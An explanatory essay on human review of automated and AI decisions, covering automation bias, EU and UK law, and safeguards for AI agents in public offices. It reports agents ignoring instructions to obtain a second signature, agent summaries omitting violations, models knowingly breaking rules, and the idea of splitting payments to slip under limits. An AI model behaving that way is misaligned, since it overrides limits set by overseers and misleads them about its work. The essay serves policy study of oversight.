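In a larger Utah trial of 9,855 cases, the judges were harsher than the formula. Figures in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) imply that when the formula recommended release, judges imposed cash bail about 80% of the time if they hadn't seen the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they had. Imai and colleagues caution that one can't tell from these raw figures which rulings were better.

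In both places the advice changed a minority of rulings and most disagreements remained, so these judges did not simply approve whatever the formula recommended. One explanation is that they had information the formula didn't use. In Wisconsin the prosecutor sometimes told the judge more about the arrest, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). But the Utah judges worked from paper files alone and disagreed with the formula even more often. Habit and status may matter more than information, in which case a junior clerk with a target to meet would probably defer more than a judge does.

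Language models may be harder to resist than a score because they can argue for their advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from a model they knew was usually but not always right. Participants who researched the answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong. The paper also re-examines earlier experiments with more hopeful results, and finds that the reviewers probably did well because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

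Small details of the job also affect how well people check an AI's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many offices create this extra effort by letting staff approve a recommendation with one click but requiring a written justification to reject it.

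*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two possible remedies. Explanations can make people rely on a system too much, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. That may be why reviewers of debt cases did better with a tool that highlighted the relevant passages. People also defer less to a machine if they must decide before seeing its answer. Deciding first is probably the better protection for serious cases, but the reviewer then has to do the whole job, which removes most of the expected time savings.

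### Why checking gets harder as software improves

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's wrong decisions but also overturns 1% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 decisions.

| System's error rate | Wrong decisions before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
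| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | about 100 | about 125 |

The same reviewer is a great help with a poor system, useless with a fairly good one, and harmful with a very good one. Real reviewers adapt, however. Someone who has approved 500 correct files in a row will overturn fewer right decisions, but will probably also read less carefully and miss more wrong decisions.

Software can also decide cases faster than people can carefully review them. If it decides 10,000 files a day and an office has 20 reviewers who each work six hours, they can spend 43 seconds on each file. The office could instead pick 200 files at random and spend 36 minutes on each. If a mistake affects 2% of all files, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one affected file, and a reviewer with half an hour may well recognise the mistake. If it affects one file in 1,000, the chance falls to 18%.

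Reading a sample of files closely seems much better than glancing at all of them, at least for finding correlated errors, but it does nothing for people whose files aren't in the sample. An office can also add files with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The office could then measure what share of these mistakes reviewers catch, a figure that few official descriptions of human review provide.

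An agent's work is harder to check than a score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the usual models of oversight assume a system that gives a person one output. An agent might take 50 steps and then summarise them, and the summary may leave out a violation, as often happened in *Unfinished-Bench*.

Green instead proposes checking the system before an agency adopts it. The agency would have to justify the software in writing and provide evidence that its planned form of human review works. It could use the software only after the public had examined the case and a democratic body had approved it. This would have exposed Robodebt's arithmetic early, if officials had described it honestly. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and evidence about how people review one model may not hold for the next. An agency would need to repeat the tests with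 each big update, which might also discourage it from updating too often.

The person affected by a decision is often its best reviewer. Deanna Amato knew when she had stopped working, information that the Australian government's formula lacked. But appeals help only people who have the time and confidence to make them, and a successful appeal usually changes only one case. An agency could fix the second weakness by treating a run of similar successful appeals as evidence against the rule and suspending it until somebody has examined it.

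### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state their side and contest the result.

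Green points out that if a rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated systems, an organisation can escape it by adding a person who approves everything, so the rule may encourage empty review. European regulators say that a token reviewer doesn't count, but outsiders can't easily prove that a reviewer never really checks the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the bank would be unable to.

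The ruling may matter a good deal for offices where AI recommends decisions and people sign them. If caseworkers follow a model's recommendation 99% of the time, a claimant has a strong argument that the model made the decision. The Wisconsin judge still disagreed with the formula in about a quarter of cases, so he would probably count as having made the decisions himself. The court didn't say how heavily people must rely on a recommendation before it counts as the decision.

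A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what the organisation must explain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court decided she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company claims its method is a trade secret, a court or regulator has to see the disputed material and weigh both sides' interests.

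An explanation of this kind suits language models well. An office can change one fact in the file, run the case again and see whether the answer changes, instead of relying on the model's stated reasons. Models' answers vary somewhat between runs, so the office would have to run each version several times. It could then tell an applicant that the model approved her loan in 19 out of 20 runs when her monthly income was €200 higher. That is more useful than a fluent explanation written by the model, though it doesn't tell her whether the rule is fair.

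The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, decide who gets public benefits or help judges apply the law. Makers have to design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Under the Act, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, but a warning does little to prevent a bias that depends so heavily on the time and effort they put into checking.

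These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, benefits and courts, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Offices are adopting agents now, so they will have well over a year to form habits before the duties apply.

Britain has instead loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the version of Article 22 that Britain had kept after leaving the EU. Organisations can now let software make most serious decisions alone if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

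The new rule relies on people to challenge wrong decisions after they have been harmed, and many of them won't. But if human sign-off is often a formality, a law that lets an office admit that software made the decision, and then guarantees a serious appeal, may protect people better than one that rewards the office for pretending a person made it. Whether it does depends on how many reviewers the offices pay for.

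### Limits that an agent can't talk its way past

Rights to review and appeal are of little use if nobody can reconstruct how a decision was made. An office can require a record of each decision that lists the documents the agent opened, the rule it applied, the facts it relied on, and the version of the model and its instructions. A claimant can then dispute a particular fact, and if a rule turns out to be wrong, the office can find every case where the agent applied it. Separate software should keep this record, not the agent. Even a complete record may run to hundreds of pages that neither the claimant nor an overworked judge will read, and it shows what the agent did more reliably than why.

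Limits on what an agent may sign or spend are cruder but often more dependable. An agent can ignore a written instruction to get a second signature, as many did in *Unfinished-Bench*. If the payment system rejects any transfer above €500 without a human's approval, the rule applies whether or not the agent chooses to follow it. The limit has to cover totals as well as single payments, since an agent could otherwise send €10,000 in 20 payments of €500. It must not be so low that staff receive hundreds of requests a day and approve them all without looking.

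Spending limits don't guard against refusals, which cost an office no money but can ruin an applicant. An office could therefore let the agent grant claims but not reject them. If 7,000 of 10,000 claims plainly qualify, staff would have to read only the other 3,000. The agent would still make some wrong payments, and staff who see only doubtful claims might grow suspicious of everyone. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for benefits that people need to live on.

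*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when instructed to. According to the paper, a government or company usually needs many people to carry out an illegal order, and some of them refuse because they fear punishment or respect the law. Agents that do whatever their users want, which the paper calls "AI henchmen", would remove this obstacle. The paper argues that designing agents to follow the law matters most when they exercise government power. The law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, so the proposal is compatible with Harari's opposition to AI personhood.

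*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a state with AI police and officials would no longer depend on human consent. A law-following agent would restore part of that check by refusing plainly illegal orders, but it would not refuse orders that are legal but monstrous, as human soldiers or officials can. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, an agent that deferred to the courts would have enforced the harsh rule.

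Laws can also be vague. If a law on vehicles doesn't settle whether a toy car counts as one, an agent has to predict how a court would rule. Robodebt shows how a government might exploit this, because officials could have given an agent only the favourable legal advice. The agent would be nearly useless if it refused whenever the law was doubtful, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the government if it always trusted the government's lawyers. A reasonable compromise might be for the agent to refuse clear violations and refer doubtful cases to a court or an independent lawyer.

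Developers also have to make the training work. In tests by Li and colleagues, models committed violations even when they recognised them as violations, but the rates varied so much between models that training probably makes a large difference. Harari is right that nobody can anticipate everything an agent will do, but the same is true of human officials. Institutions train officials anyway, and also use safeguards that don't depend on that training, such as locking the safe.

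### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

All these protections assume that people want to keep the final say. In late November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep it. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than any human). Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

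The argument for handing decisions to AI resembles the one for self-driving cars. If statistics show that the software kills fewer people than human drivers, it becomes hard to justify letting humans drive. According to Mills, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that AI should make decisions on which lives depend, once society has had time to adapt. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

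Executives at rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, who in 2025 praised the obedience of AI agents and now works for OpenAI, told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

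Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reported that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even at a cost in efficiency or security. He accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, since they are building much the same products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

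Amodei's main complaint was that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from start to finish. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. The distinction is clear in those cases because none of them gives the AI authority over another person's rights, and people broadly agree on what counts as success.

The distinction between performing a task and making policy is much less clear in a bureaucracy. Deciding one benefit claim looks like a task, but deciding all of them, including the odd cases the legislature never considered, amounts to making policy. Lipsky observed this of human officials long before AI. A ministry could therefore hand much of government over to AI one task at a time, without anyone having proposed that AI should govern.
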